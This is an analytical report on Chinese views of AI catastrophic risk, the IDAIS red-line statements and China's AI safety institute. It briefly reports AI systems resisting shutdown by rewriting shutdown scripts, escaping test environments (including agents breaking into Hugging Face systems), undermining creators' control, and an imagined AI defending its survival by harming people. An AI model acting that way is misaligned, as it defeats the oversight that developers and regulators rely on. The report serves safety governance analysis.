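Xue Lan speaks as a policy scholar and worries more about institutions. In April 2026 he and Zeng joined a panel on the existential threat of AI with the American senator Bernie Sanders. Zeng said there that scientists had no practical way to keep superintelligence from causing a catastrophe. Xue complained that the many regional and bilateral agreements on AI were "fragmented" and less effective than they should be. He did not propose a limit on AI development in that remark.

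Some experts on the security side of *anquan* share the scientists' fear that AI could turn on people. One is Fang Binxing, a network security specialist often called the father of the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system. In 2020 he wrote that if AI systems came to defend a "right to survive" and were willing to harm people to protect themselves, the result would be disaster for humanity.

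### Scientists who want safety to catch up

Zhang Bo, Zhou Bowen and Huang Tiejun accept that AI is dangerous but put most of their effort into asking for better safeguards.

Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, told the Wuzhen internet conference in 2022 that he and his colleagues had expected to lose control of robots only when machines approached human intelligence. Instead, he said, "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that engineers cannot reliably explain or direct neural networks, the trained systems behind modern AI.

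Logogram sets out the legal constraints and public scrutiny he wanted for deliberate misuse. For accidents, he wanted rigorous evaluation, supervision from research through to use, and remedies prepared in advance. At that time he dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons, and considered deepfake fraud the pressing danger. He also believes that intelligence and control conflict, because a machine needs some freedom to become intelligent. If he is right, every safeguard reduces a machine's ability somewhat, and companies in a race will be tempted to use fewer safeguards.

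Zhou Bowen's main proposal is the "AI-45° Law", under which each gain in AI's ability should come with an equal gain in safety. The name refers to the 45-degree line on a graph of ability against safety. Zhou often complains that work on safety lags behind.

Zhou's rule that safety should advance as fast as ability could require a good deal of restraint. If a laboratory's models gained three points of ability a year and its safety methods gained one on the same scale, the laboratory would have to triple its progress on safety or cut the growth in ability by two-thirds. Zhou asks for faster safety work. A regulator who applied his rule literally would also have to slow the growth in ability whenever safety work failed to speed up, but there is no agreed scale for measuring either.

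Huang Tiejun's views go back furthest, to 2015, when he wrote that no fundamental barrier prevented a "superbrain" that surpassed the human one. He was hopeful, though he admitted that whether people would meet angels or devils "remains to be seen". With Gao Wen and five others, he also wrote the 2021 paper that treated catastrophe as the default result of an intelligence explosion. The paper proposed understanding AI systems better, aligning and controlling them, and standardising how developers build and train them. Logogram finds much of it confused. For example, the paper proposes using evolutionary algorithms to teach AI human values, then calls this extremely difficult.

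Huang signed a call for a pause in 2023. By mid-2025 he preferred to develop defences faster, and said that people should build a stronger shield rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp. Elsewhere he said he wanted as much investment in managing risks as in development, but doubted it would happen.

His comparison suits misuse, where one AI system might find and repair the software flaws that another would exploit. It suits loss of control less well, because there the defense has to restrain the AI system itself, which gets harder as the system becomes more capable.

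### Signatures on open letters

Chinese scientists have also signed international statements, which asked for very different things.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Such a pause is restraint at the third level, though a short one. Huang and Zeng both signed. The institute at first accepted names without checking them, and someone signed as Xi Jinping, so a name on the early list is weak evidence that the person signed. Huang clearly supported the letter, because he was still talking about it two years later. He credited it with delaying GPT-5, which Logogram considers implausible.

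In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zeng and Zhang Ya-Qin signed it. The statement included no call to stop or delay AI development, so Gao Wen could have agreed with it and still opposed a slowdown.

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement went further than either. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that this could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed it. Unlike the 2023 letter, it set no end date. But it applied only to superintelligence, so a signatory could still support all the Chinese government's plans for AI in factories and hospitals.

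### Gao Wen and Gong Ke against a slowdown

Gao Wen and Gong Ke made their case at a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026, two days after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published essays. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted the US government to have the power to halt any model too powerful to contain easily, and developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. Anthropic had delayed training its own next model by at least six weeks. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wanted limits on how far superintelligence could surpass people.

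Gao directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on the committee that advises the government on AI strategy. He makes an exception for systems that exceed their design or rewrite their own goals. This brings him closer to Amodei than the headlines suggested, because Amodei's proposed waiting period also concerns AI that could escape its makers by improving itself. They differ mainly over the burden of proof. Amodei's wait would apply before anyone had shown a particular model was dangerous, whereas Gao objects to curbs based on a single worry.

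Gao also told the forum that cooperation between China and the United States would speed up AI. Many Western advocates of cooperation hope it will let both countries slow down, so the two sides could agree to cooperate while expecting opposite results.

Gong preferred to rely on evidence and market forces, and he objected to letting powerful people with vested interests set the pace of AI. He had reason to be suspicious, since Anthropic had sold shares to the public two weeks before Amodei's essay and Amodei was backing three bills to tighten American export controls on technology such as AI chips. Chinese scholars had raised a similar doubt in June, when Anthropic called for a slowdown days after it reportedly filed to go public. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) drew attention to the timing.

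However, a warning can be true even if the person giving it has a motive, and Anthropic could lose ground to its American rivals by delaying. Market forces are also a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe, since most of the harm would fall on outsiders.

Gong argued that AI is an engineering system and not an uncontrollable force of nature, because people build it. Engineers also built neural networks, but Zhang Bo said in his speech at Wuzhen that they had already lost control of them.

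After the September summit between Xi and Trump, the two governments announced a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. According to Free Press Journal, Gong wanted them to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents they must report. Such an agreement would be restraint at the first level between the two countries. It would give Gong the evidence that he thinks should set the pace, but only after something had gone wrong.

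### Company leaders

Chinese company leaders say less about catastrophe than the scientists do, and none of those quoted here has asked for a slowdown.

Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, which makes China's best-known AI chips, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk that American companies were debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could feel those risks, though he acknowledged the need for balance (Reuters, cited in Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*).

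Xu's reasoning would give every country that is behind a reason to race until it reached the danger. But a follower can also learn by studying the leader's accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chinese developers could learn from that without a model as capable as OpenAI's, if the Americans published enough detail.

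Thorbecke reports that Liang Wenfeng, the founder and chief executive of DeepSeek, put his name to a company paper that calls the behaviour of AI agents "untrustworthy". Liang therefore accepts that agents misbehave, but this is weak evidence of what he thinks about catastrophic risk, because the word could also describe an agent that deletes the wrong file.

Zhipu and Tencent were both represented at a summit on AGI in Beijing on 10 January 2026, which Zhipu hosted with Tsinghua. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translated about half of the discussion. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's principal AI researcher and formerly of OpenAI, listed what held China back:

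- Chinese factories could not make enough advanced chips, mainly because they lacked the lithography machines that print circuits.
- Chinese businesses were less willing than American ones to pay for AI.
- Too few Chinese researchers would take very risky bets.

Yao Shunyu used "risk" to mean the risk of failing. He said Chinese researchers preferred "safer problems" such as pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model), which others had already shown to work. He wanted more people to try ideas such as continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its initial training. Progress in continual learning could also help AI systems improve themselves.

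Zhipu made self-improvement a goal of its own in July. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that China is further along in this work than many in the West realise, partly because its researchers describe it in different terms.

### Human-level AI and superintelligence

A speaker can believe in AGI, which would match human abilities, but doubt superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Official policy emphasizes neither. Gong told the January panel that the AI Plus plan is meant to spread AI through the economy, not to develop AGI. Companies are more ambitious, though Alibaba's roadmap towards superintelligence seems to go further than most.

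On 9 January 2026, People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, published a dialogue between Zeng and one of its commentators titled *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why is the world paying attention to superintelligence?"). The commentator began with the same distinction, contrasting people's enthusiasm for AGI with the way they talk about superintelligence.

Some of the scientists' fears are about AI that already exists. Zhang Bo thinks people have already lost some control over simple systems, and Zeng's warning about agents applies to products on sale today. Others depend on superintelligence, such as Zeng's fear that people will be like ants to a far more intelligent being, which would have little reason to treat them kindly.

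Huang's forecasts leave almost no gap between AGI and superintelligence. He expects that by about 2045 AI will be able to do anything people can do and will work orders of magnitude faster, which most writers would call superintelligence. On this timetable, a government that wanted AGI for its economy but also wanted to ban superintelligence would have to stop development almost as soon as it achieved AGI.

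Someone who expects superintelligence within five years, and thinks China could build it first, gives up much more by supporting a ban on it than someone who thinks it is fifty years away. Yao's and Zhang Ya-Qin's signatures on the 2025 statement are therefore hard to weigh without knowing when they expect superintelligence.

### What each speaker has asked for

The table places each speaker at the level of their most demanding request described above. The levels are testing and reporting (1), delaying or limiting a release (2), pausing or capping training (3), and accepting verified international limits (4).

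| Speaker | Most demanding request | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | Six-month training pause (2023) | 3 |
| Huang Tiejun | Six-month training pause (2023); by 2025 he preferred faster defences | 3, later about 1 |
| Andrew Yao | Ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe and the public supports it (2025) | 3, for superintelligence only |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | The same ban (2025) | 3, for superintelligence only |
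| Gao Wen | Limits on systems that exceed their design or rewrite their goals (2026) | 2 or 3, for those systems only |
| Zhang Bo | Evaluation, supervision and laws against misuse (2022) | 1 |
| Zhou Bowen | Safety progress equal to progress in ability | 1 as he applies it, 3 if taken literally |
| Gong Ke | Mandatory incident reporting (2026) | 1 |
| Xue Lan | No specific limit; he criticised existing agreements as fragmented (2026) | None |
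| Liang Wenfeng | No request; the paper he co-wrote warns about agents (2026) | None |
| Eric Xu | No request for restraint; he suggested speeding up (2026) | None |
| Yao Shunyu | No request for restraint; he wanted bolder research (2026) | None |

The placements of Gao and Zhou are the least certain, because neither explained how a regulator should apply his principle. Nobody in the table individually called for the fourth level, but the joint statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists, come closer to it.

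All four people who clearly reach the third level did so by signing a letter organised by an American nonprofit. Signing a text others wrote is easier than drafting a proposal for a training cap and taking it to a ministry. In their own speeches, they mostly warn of danger or ask for research and better governance, so a Chinese official who read only those speeches would rarely see a call to stop.

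### How much the statements reveal

Collections of quotations cannot show how common a view is. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) compared public statements from the US and China. For China, they searched for the usual term for AGI, then for related words such as "existential risk" and "alignment", which means making AI do what people intend. They favoured officials and academics who advise the government. For both countries, they looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety, and deliberately left out the debate over how likely such risks are.

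They found experts in both countries who feared intelligence explosions and AI escaping human control. They described the Chinese scholars worried about existential risk as an influential minority. They also noticed that Chinese safety texts addressed content that breaches the Party's limits on speech. They call their method subjective and don't claim to have covered the whole debate.

Their study is good evidence that Chinese experts know these ideas and take them seriously enough to repeat them. It is weaker evidence that the Chinese and American establishments think alike, because the Chinese warnings of disaster came from academics, while some of the American ones came from members of Congress. The strongest official Chinese text was the TC260 passage on long-term risks, which told companies to be cautious with models able to deceive people or copy themselves. That passage was later dropped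 from the draft national standard.

Quotation can also leave out a speaker's main point. Wasil and Durgin quote the 2021 paper's sentence on catastrophe but omit the paper's countermeasures, so a reader might think its authors support a halt. If Qian is right that Chinese researchers have their own words for self-improving AI, searches for Western terms will miss some of what they say about it and could understate their concern.

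The same few people also appear repeatedly. MIRI quotes Zeng on ants, as do Wasil and Durgin, and Logogram chose its three scientists because they were among the most vocal. Only a survey with a known sample of Chinese AI researchers could show whether these speakers are typical.

News reports can distort the other side's views as well. The widely repeated remarks by Gao and Gong come from one report in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper. International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) summarised it for American readers, and the Russian state agency TASS did so for Russians. In the Russian version on 72news.ru, Gao refuses to restrict AI "because of one fear or another", but the opening sentence says Chinese specialists reject fear of losing control as a reason to slow down. Gao had actually made an exception for systems that might escape their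 design.

Xie (2026), in *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*, reported the forum's opening for Xinhua, China's state news agency. The article quoted university leaders and Hong Kong's justice secretary on trustworthy AI and legal frameworks but did not mention the dispute with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its readers would have learned that experts wanted good governance, but not that they rejected a slowdown, which the South China Morning Post reported.

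Logogram thinks it unlikely that Chinese scientists talk about safety mainly to reassure foreigners, as some observers suspect, because most of the speeches it cites were given in Chinese to Chinese audiences, with no publicity abroad. Zeng's near-identical warnings in New York and Beijing support that judgement. Logogram does find it plausible that some experts, especially those whose interest in safety is recent and limited, raise it to join a global class of farsighted scientists.

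Censorship and caution affect statements on both sides. Some experts repeat messages that officials have given them. Experts can also speak less freely once the leadership takes a position, so the date of a statement matters. When Huang wrote about angels and devils in 2015 and Fang imagined machines fighting for survival in 2020, they had little official language on the subject to copy. After Xi spoke of loss of control in July 2026, a scientist who used the phrase took no risk and revealed less about his own beliefs.

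The same caution applies to Gao's "development is paramount", which echoes the Party's saying on development and security. He may fully believe it, but a government adviser would have good reason to say it in public either way. His exception for systems that rewrite their own goals is better evidence of his own judgement, because he could have repeated the slogan without it.

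## International safety dialogues and China's AI safety institute

Senior Chinese scientists have asked for more in joint statements with foreign colleagues than any of them has asked for alone. Most of those statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of small meetings that began in October 2023. Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, the Canadian Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, convened the first meeting. Participants speak for themselves, not their governments, though several of the Chinese participants advise their government.

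### The five statements

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. Four of the 19 signatories worked in mainland China: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). The signatories wanted governments to register every model above a set level of capability, including open-source copies, to monitor large data centres and to require independent audits. They also wanted red lines, limits that no AI system may cross, and said that crossing one should "mandate immediate termination of an AI system" and all its copies.

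*Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from Russell's research centre, CHAI, prints the text in English and Chinese, and the Chinese version is stricter. In the English version, developers of the most advanced models "should" show regulators, during training and before release, that a system will not cross a red line. In the Chinese version, they "must" do so to obtain the regulators' approval. That comes close to a licence to train, which is restraint at the third level.

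The second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, turned the idea of red lines into a list. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five:

1. **Replication and improvement.** No system should be able to copy or upgrade itself unless people explicitly approve and help.
2. **Power seeking.** No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
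3. **Weapons.** No system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction".
4. **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
5. **Deception.** No system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

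The scientists put the burden of proof on developers. They wanted countries to start registering large training runs immediately, and wanted access to global markets to depend on an international audit of each country's rules.

Thirteen of the roughly two dozen signatories came from China. They included Xue Lan, Huang Tiejun, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, Zhipu's chief executive Zhang Peng and ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang. On the second day the group met senior officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), a press release from the nonprofit FAR.AI, says the officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement. The release does not name the officials, and expressing enthusiasm did not commit them to any action.

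Since Zhang Peng signed the statement, his company, Zhipu, has set out to build self-improving systems. Zhipu could argue that its plan complies with the first red line, which permits self-improvement that people approve and assist. But the line also forbids building a system that could improve itself without people, and the statement includes no test for when a system has reached that point.

At the third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, the scientists proposed that governments could enforce red lines using early-warning thresholds, levels of capability that suggest a model is close to a red line. If the red line were a model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, the threshold might be a model that gives a trained biologist substantial help. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above it would have to submit a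 "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince scientists that the design is safe. States could require independent experts' approval of the safety case before training continued.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also contains the series' clearest call for restraint at the fourth level. The signatories wanted a longer-term international regime "to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks". They called for research into ways for states to check each other's declarations of large training runs, through audits, software records or mechanisms built into AI chips. The signatories included Yao, Xue, Fu, Zeng, Zhipu's chief scientist Tang Jie and two researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory. Accepting controls inside chips is a considerable concession for Chinese scientists, because American companies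 design many of the best AI chips.

The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. Earlier statements had treated AI that escapes control as a future danger. This time the signatories wrote that some systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the series' own account, lists three demands:

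- Developers should have to evaluate advanced models rigorously, attack them in tests to find weaknesses, and monitor them before and after release.
- The international community should set verifiable global red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks.
- Researchers should develop systems that are safe by design, instead of adding safeguards afterwards.

The list of Shanghai signatories survives in a third-party copy of the IDAIS website, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. It includes Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, so by 2025 people from a state technical body were also signing. Zhou Bowen attended and his laboratory co-hosted, but the list includes only two of his researchers and not Zhou himself. He may have had less freedom to sign than they did, or the copy may be incomplete.

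The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, focused on AI-enabled attacks. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a notice from the institute that Zhang Ya-Qin founded, includes the statement in Chinese and English. The signatories expected terrorists, criminals and even lone individuals to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and biological misuse to follow soon after. They asked governments and developers to agree on cyber capability thresholds that would trigger testing and delayed release, "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They mentioned loss of control only briefly, near the end.

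Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that Yao and Zhang both signed. The delay they endorsed could hurt Chinese companies more than American ones, because the signatories considered it particularly important for open-weight models, and many of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. Fu Ying had taken a different view in February 2025, arguing that open models may be easier to misuse but that their transparency helps people find problems.

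| Meeting | Chinese co-hosts | New element | Most demanding request | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | None | Registration and shutdown | Proof of safety to regulators during training | 3 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | BAAI | Five red lines | Market access tied to an international audit | 4 |
| Venice, September 2024 | None | Safety cases and verification | A regime to prevent the most dangerous models | 4 |
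| Shanghai, July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Evidence that current models resist control | Verifiable global red lines | 4 |
| London, April 2026 | None | Attacks by criminals and terrorists | Legally required delays to release | 2 |

London's demands rank lower on the scale, but Beijing may be more likely to accept them. After the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in July 2026, Asia Society judged that Chinese regulators were unlikely to take up proposals built around loss of control but might be more open to proposals to stop bad actors in cyber, biology and chemistry.

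### Who runs the dialogues and who stays away

The Safe AI Forum, founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, organises the meetings. It began as a project of FAR.AI. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* states that the forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, but does not name the forum's donors. Local partners have included the Ditchley Foundation, the Berggruen Institute in Venice and an AI governance centre at Oxford University.

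Western organisers provide the secretariat for the dialogues, so a sceptical Chinese official could dismiss the statements as foreign work that Chinese experts merely signed. However, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin helped found the series, so they did more than sign an American letter. State-backed laboratories also hosted two of the meetings in China, which they are unlikely to have done if the authorities had objected.

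Few companies have taken part. People from Zhipu, ByteDance, the startup StepFun and the security firm RealAI signed at least one of the first four statements, but no one from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot or Huawei did. Zhipu was the only Chinese model company with signatories on two statements. Few Americans from the leading laboratories signed either. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, and no one signed as an employee of OpenAI or Google.

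The absence of regulators matters more for restraint. No one from the CAC, which can hold back a chatbot's release, signed any of the four. Nor did Gao Wen, Zhang Bo or Gong Ke. The dialogues thus bring together the Chinese scientists most worried about catastrophe, but few people who disagree with them or would have to enforce a limit.

Chinese scientists also take part in larger forums whose statements are less demanding. In April 2025 Singapore's government held a scientific conference on AI safety, which produced the Singapore Consensus, a paper on ways to make AI safer (Euronews, 2025). Singapore held a second exchange in May 2026 to encourage governments and companies to invest enough in safety research for it to keep pace with AI's capabilities. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) names Pan Xudong of Fudan University, who had also signed in Shanghai, Du Yuejin of Zhejiang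 University and Xiao Yajun of Huawei. A company can support more safety research without delaying its products, which may help explain why Huawei appears here and not among the IDAIS signatories.

The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that Bengio leads, also has Chinese contributors. Zeng Yi sat on the expert panel for the 2025 edition, Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped write it. The 2026 edition names Yao and Zhang. At home, Chinese advisers can cite the report's assessment of the risks as partly their own work, although it does not recommend restraint.

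### How China's AI safety institute came about

At Bletchley in November 2023, the British and American governments announced the first AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test advanced AI. Drawing on dozens of interviews, Singer and colleagues found that the announcement encouraged a small group of Chinese experts to seek an institute of their own. In June 2024, several Chinese panellists at BAAI's annual conference welcomed the idea after Max Tegmark, an American physicist and safety campaigner, raised it. A month later the Party promised a system for overseeing AI *anquan*, which some took as a sign of support from China's leaders.

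Several groups then competed for the role of China's AI safety institute. New institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent the Chinese institute. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. In September he showed a slide at the United Nations that presented a similarly named network as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. He later led a safety institute for the city of Beijing. Rumours about a national institute spread through the rest of 2024, but the government announced nothing.

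The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) finally launched in February 2025, at an official side event of the Paris summit. Xue Lan's governance institute at Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, hosted the launch. The association is a network of existing organisations, so the government did not have to choose among the competing ones.

The institute's members include Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). CCID's inclusion surprised Singer and colleagues because the center works mainly on industrial development, coordinates bodies such as the national semiconductor association and also serves the arms industry. They suggest that CCID may provide administrative support or represent development interests against safety interests.

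Tsinghua is at the centre of the association, which lists the university's address and telephone number as its own. Yao, Xue, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi were the most closely involved in building it, and each had signed at least two IDAIS statements by its launch. Fu publicly championed it and described it as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes, though its website does not mention her. CnAISDA's names suit different audiences, with safety first in English and development first in Chinese.

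### Its powers compared with Britain's institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, is the natural comparison because it was among the first such institutes and has disclosed its resources. The table shows both bodies as of mid-2025, when Singer and colleagues published their paper.

| | UK AI Security Institute | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 full-time | No dedicated staff visible |
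| Budget | £50 million a year | No separate budget visible |
| Access to models | Tests models together with their developers | No sign of access of its own |
| Evaluations | Tests for dangerous abilities, for example in biology and hacking | None of its own; some members test models separately |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

Neither China's AI safety institute, CnAISDA, nor Britain's is a regulator, so neither can block a model. But the British institute can find a dangerous ability before a model is released to the public and warn ministers and the developer. CnAISDA would need CAICT, BAAI or Shanghai AI Laboratory to do the testing, and outsiders cannot always judge the quality of their tests.

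Karson Elmgren and his co-authors describe CnAISDA as a platform for engagement abroad with an advisory role at home. They think the government backed it mainly to win a place in global discussions, though its founders are sincerely worried about catastrophe. CnAISDA gives foreign institutes a Chinese counterpart and lets China join discussions outside the United Nations, Beijing's preferred venue, but it places no new duty on Chinese developers.

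They expect CnAISDA to have most of its influence through its members, whose standing it raises. TC260 later chose Zhou Bowen, the head of a member laboratory, to chair its AI safety group, which gives this view some support. But Zhou already had a senior post and a well-known safety proposal, so TC260 might have chosen him without CnAISDA.

The association's public work since its launch has consisted largely of meetings. In July 2025 it organised a three-hour session at WAIC, the conference's first main session devoted to AI safety. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned there that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Huo Fupeng, a director at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main economic planning body, said that several institutions had founded CnAISDA "with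 the support of the government", which no official had publicly confirmed before.

Singer and colleagues had named that same conference as an early test of CnAISDA's influence, to see whether top leaders would take frontier safety seriously and whether concrete commitments would follow. Premier Li Qiang said in his speech that people should always control AI, but Concordia AI found his message very similar to the one he had given a year earlier. CnAISDA was able to attract officials but obtained no specific promises. The session produced a new version of the companies' safety commitments, which mentioned frontier risks without specifying which ones.

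On 18 July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed-door evening discussion at WAIC on AI safety and critical infrastructure. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists its themes as evaluation, standards and cooperation. Three months earlier in London, Yao had signed a statement whose first priority on cyberattacks was protecting critical infrastructure. His Tsinghua institute was one of the co-hosts of the Shanghai discussion. This suggests that ideas pass from IDAIS to CnAISDA through the people who belong to both.

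Beijing's main institutional effort at that conference was to launch a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. It had 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy, according to Asia Society. Li had first proposed such a body in 2025, with sharing the benefits of AI among its main aims. CnAISDA still had no testing programme that outsiders could see.

### Following the red lines into Chinese documents

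The demand for red lines is a good test of whether the dialogues change anything in China, because its date, wording and list of red lines are known. Chinese officials also speak of red lines for farmland and nature protection, so evidence of influence requires a closer match to the demand than the phrase alone.

CnAISDA's launch document of February 2025 resembles the scientists' earlier statements from Venice and Beijing. In Venice, the scientists wrote of the need to "build further scientific consensus on risks and red lines" and to set early-warning thresholds. The English version of the launch document, reproduced by Singer and colleagues, calls for "scientific consensus in terms of risks and red lines" and for early-warning thresholds on systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. In Beijing, the scientists wanted governments to have "levers to stem distribution and operation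 of dangerous models". The Chinese version of the launch document calls for the means to curb the "distribution and operation" (分发和运营) of dangerous models. Yao, Xue and Fu signed both statements and helped to build CnAISDA, so they very probably carried the wording across.

The launch document, however, leaves out the five lines, the registration of training runs and the burden of proof on developers. Its Chinese version is also weaker than the English on one point, because it calls for early warning about dangerous systems but omits the word "thresholds". Foreigners in Paris therefore read a more exact demand than Chinese officials would have read at home.

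In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the closest match in content to the Beijing red lines, a framework for managing severe AI risks with its own red lines and early-warning indicators. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, deception, manipulation of people and collusion between systems. Of the five Beijing lines, all but power seeking have a clear counterpart there. Two of the laboratory's researchers and Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement that month. The framework is only a guideline and binds no company. It also follows the form of Western developers' safety frameworks, so the Beijing list may not have been its only source.

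Company commitments give the first sign of resistance. Wei Kai, who chairs the general working group of the industry alliance through which Chinese companies signed their safety pledges, was among those who endorsed global red lines at the Shanghai dialogue. The dialogue ended on 25 July 2025, and the alliance's revised commitments came out the next day at CnAISDA's session. According to Concordia AI's summary, the commitments include preventing risks "in frontier fields" but contain no red lines and do not define the risks. The Shanghai meeting ended too late to have changed them, but the Beijing list of red lines was already 16 months old and was still left out.

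Individual company figures have gone further. Zhipu's chief executive signed in Beijing in March 2024, and two months later, at the Seoul AI summit, the company joined an international pledge by developers to set risk thresholds that would trigger safety measures. MiniMax and 01.AI joined the pledge in 2025. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists Tang Jie and Tse as initial signatories of another international appeal. Zhipu's record is the best evidence that attending a dialogue is associated with making a firmer promise, though this may be because companies already willing to promise are the ones that attend.

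Chinese government documents have adopted the vocabulary of AI safety scientists more readily than the limits those scientists propose. Concordia AI's review of the safety provisions in the *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which China issued at WAIC in July 2025, lists risk assessments, shared testing platforms and exchanges of information about threats, but not red lines. The Venice signatories called AI safety a global public good, meaning that countries should pay for it together and keep it apart from their rivalry. The plan calls AI itself "an international public good that benefits humanity". This is close to the scientists' wording, but it is an argument for spreading the technology and could support faster deployment.

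In July 2026 Xi referred in public to the loss of control of AI, a central concern of the dialogues from the start. Specialists in the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, identified this as his first known mention of it. Some doubted that he meant AI pursuing its own goals. He distinguished inherent risks from secondary ones, which could mean he was worried about flaws in the models themselves. But a Party journal had just discussed human control in a wider sense that includes people keeping their own judgement and power. Either way, the speech falls far short of a rule requiring developers to stop.

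The dialogues have not led to any binding rule. The draft national standard left out TC260's warning about deceptive models, and the committee's priorities for 2026 do not mention loss of control. According to Asia Society, regulators remain focused on content and information security. China's existing registry also falls short of what the scientists demanded, because it covers algorithms and services offered to the public but not training runs inside a laboratory.

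Some of the scientists' apparent influence may also reflect ideas that began in the government. In July 2023, three months before the first IDAIS meeting, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that mankind must keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments" (quoted in MIRI's collection). The Oxford signatories then asked for rapid shutdown procedures. They added who should press the button and what an AI system would have to do before someone was obliged to press it, which officials had left out.

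## Safety research and tests of Chinese models

Tests can give Chinese officials evidence about a particular Chinese model, in addition to the opinions that eminent scientists offer in joint statements. Since 2025, testers in China and Britain have reported that some Chinese models write working attack code for beginners, rewrite the scripts meant to shut them down, or get around the limits of a test environment. Nobody has publicly shown that such a finding stopped or delayed a release.

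### The size of the research field

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reports that Chinese researchers published nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety in the six months to spring 2024, up from 6 a month in the previous seven months. The total over the 13 months was roughly 130 papers.

The list covered only papers and preprints that had a substantial contribution from Chinese authors and dealt with large models or AI models built for scientific research. This rule kept the list clear but excluded safety work on smaller models, which is partly why interpretability (explaining what happens inside a model) looked weak. Alignment was the most common subject.

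Concordia AI also identified 11 key research groups, mostly in universities. It listed a group if one person was among the last two or three authors, who usually guide the work, on at least three papers. Its October 2023 list had 13 groups, but its criteria were much looser then, so the drop is not evidence of a decline. Eight of the 11 had a leader who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award, or who ranked among the most cited 2 percent of scientists in the field. Concordia AI calls these measures incomplete and slow to change.

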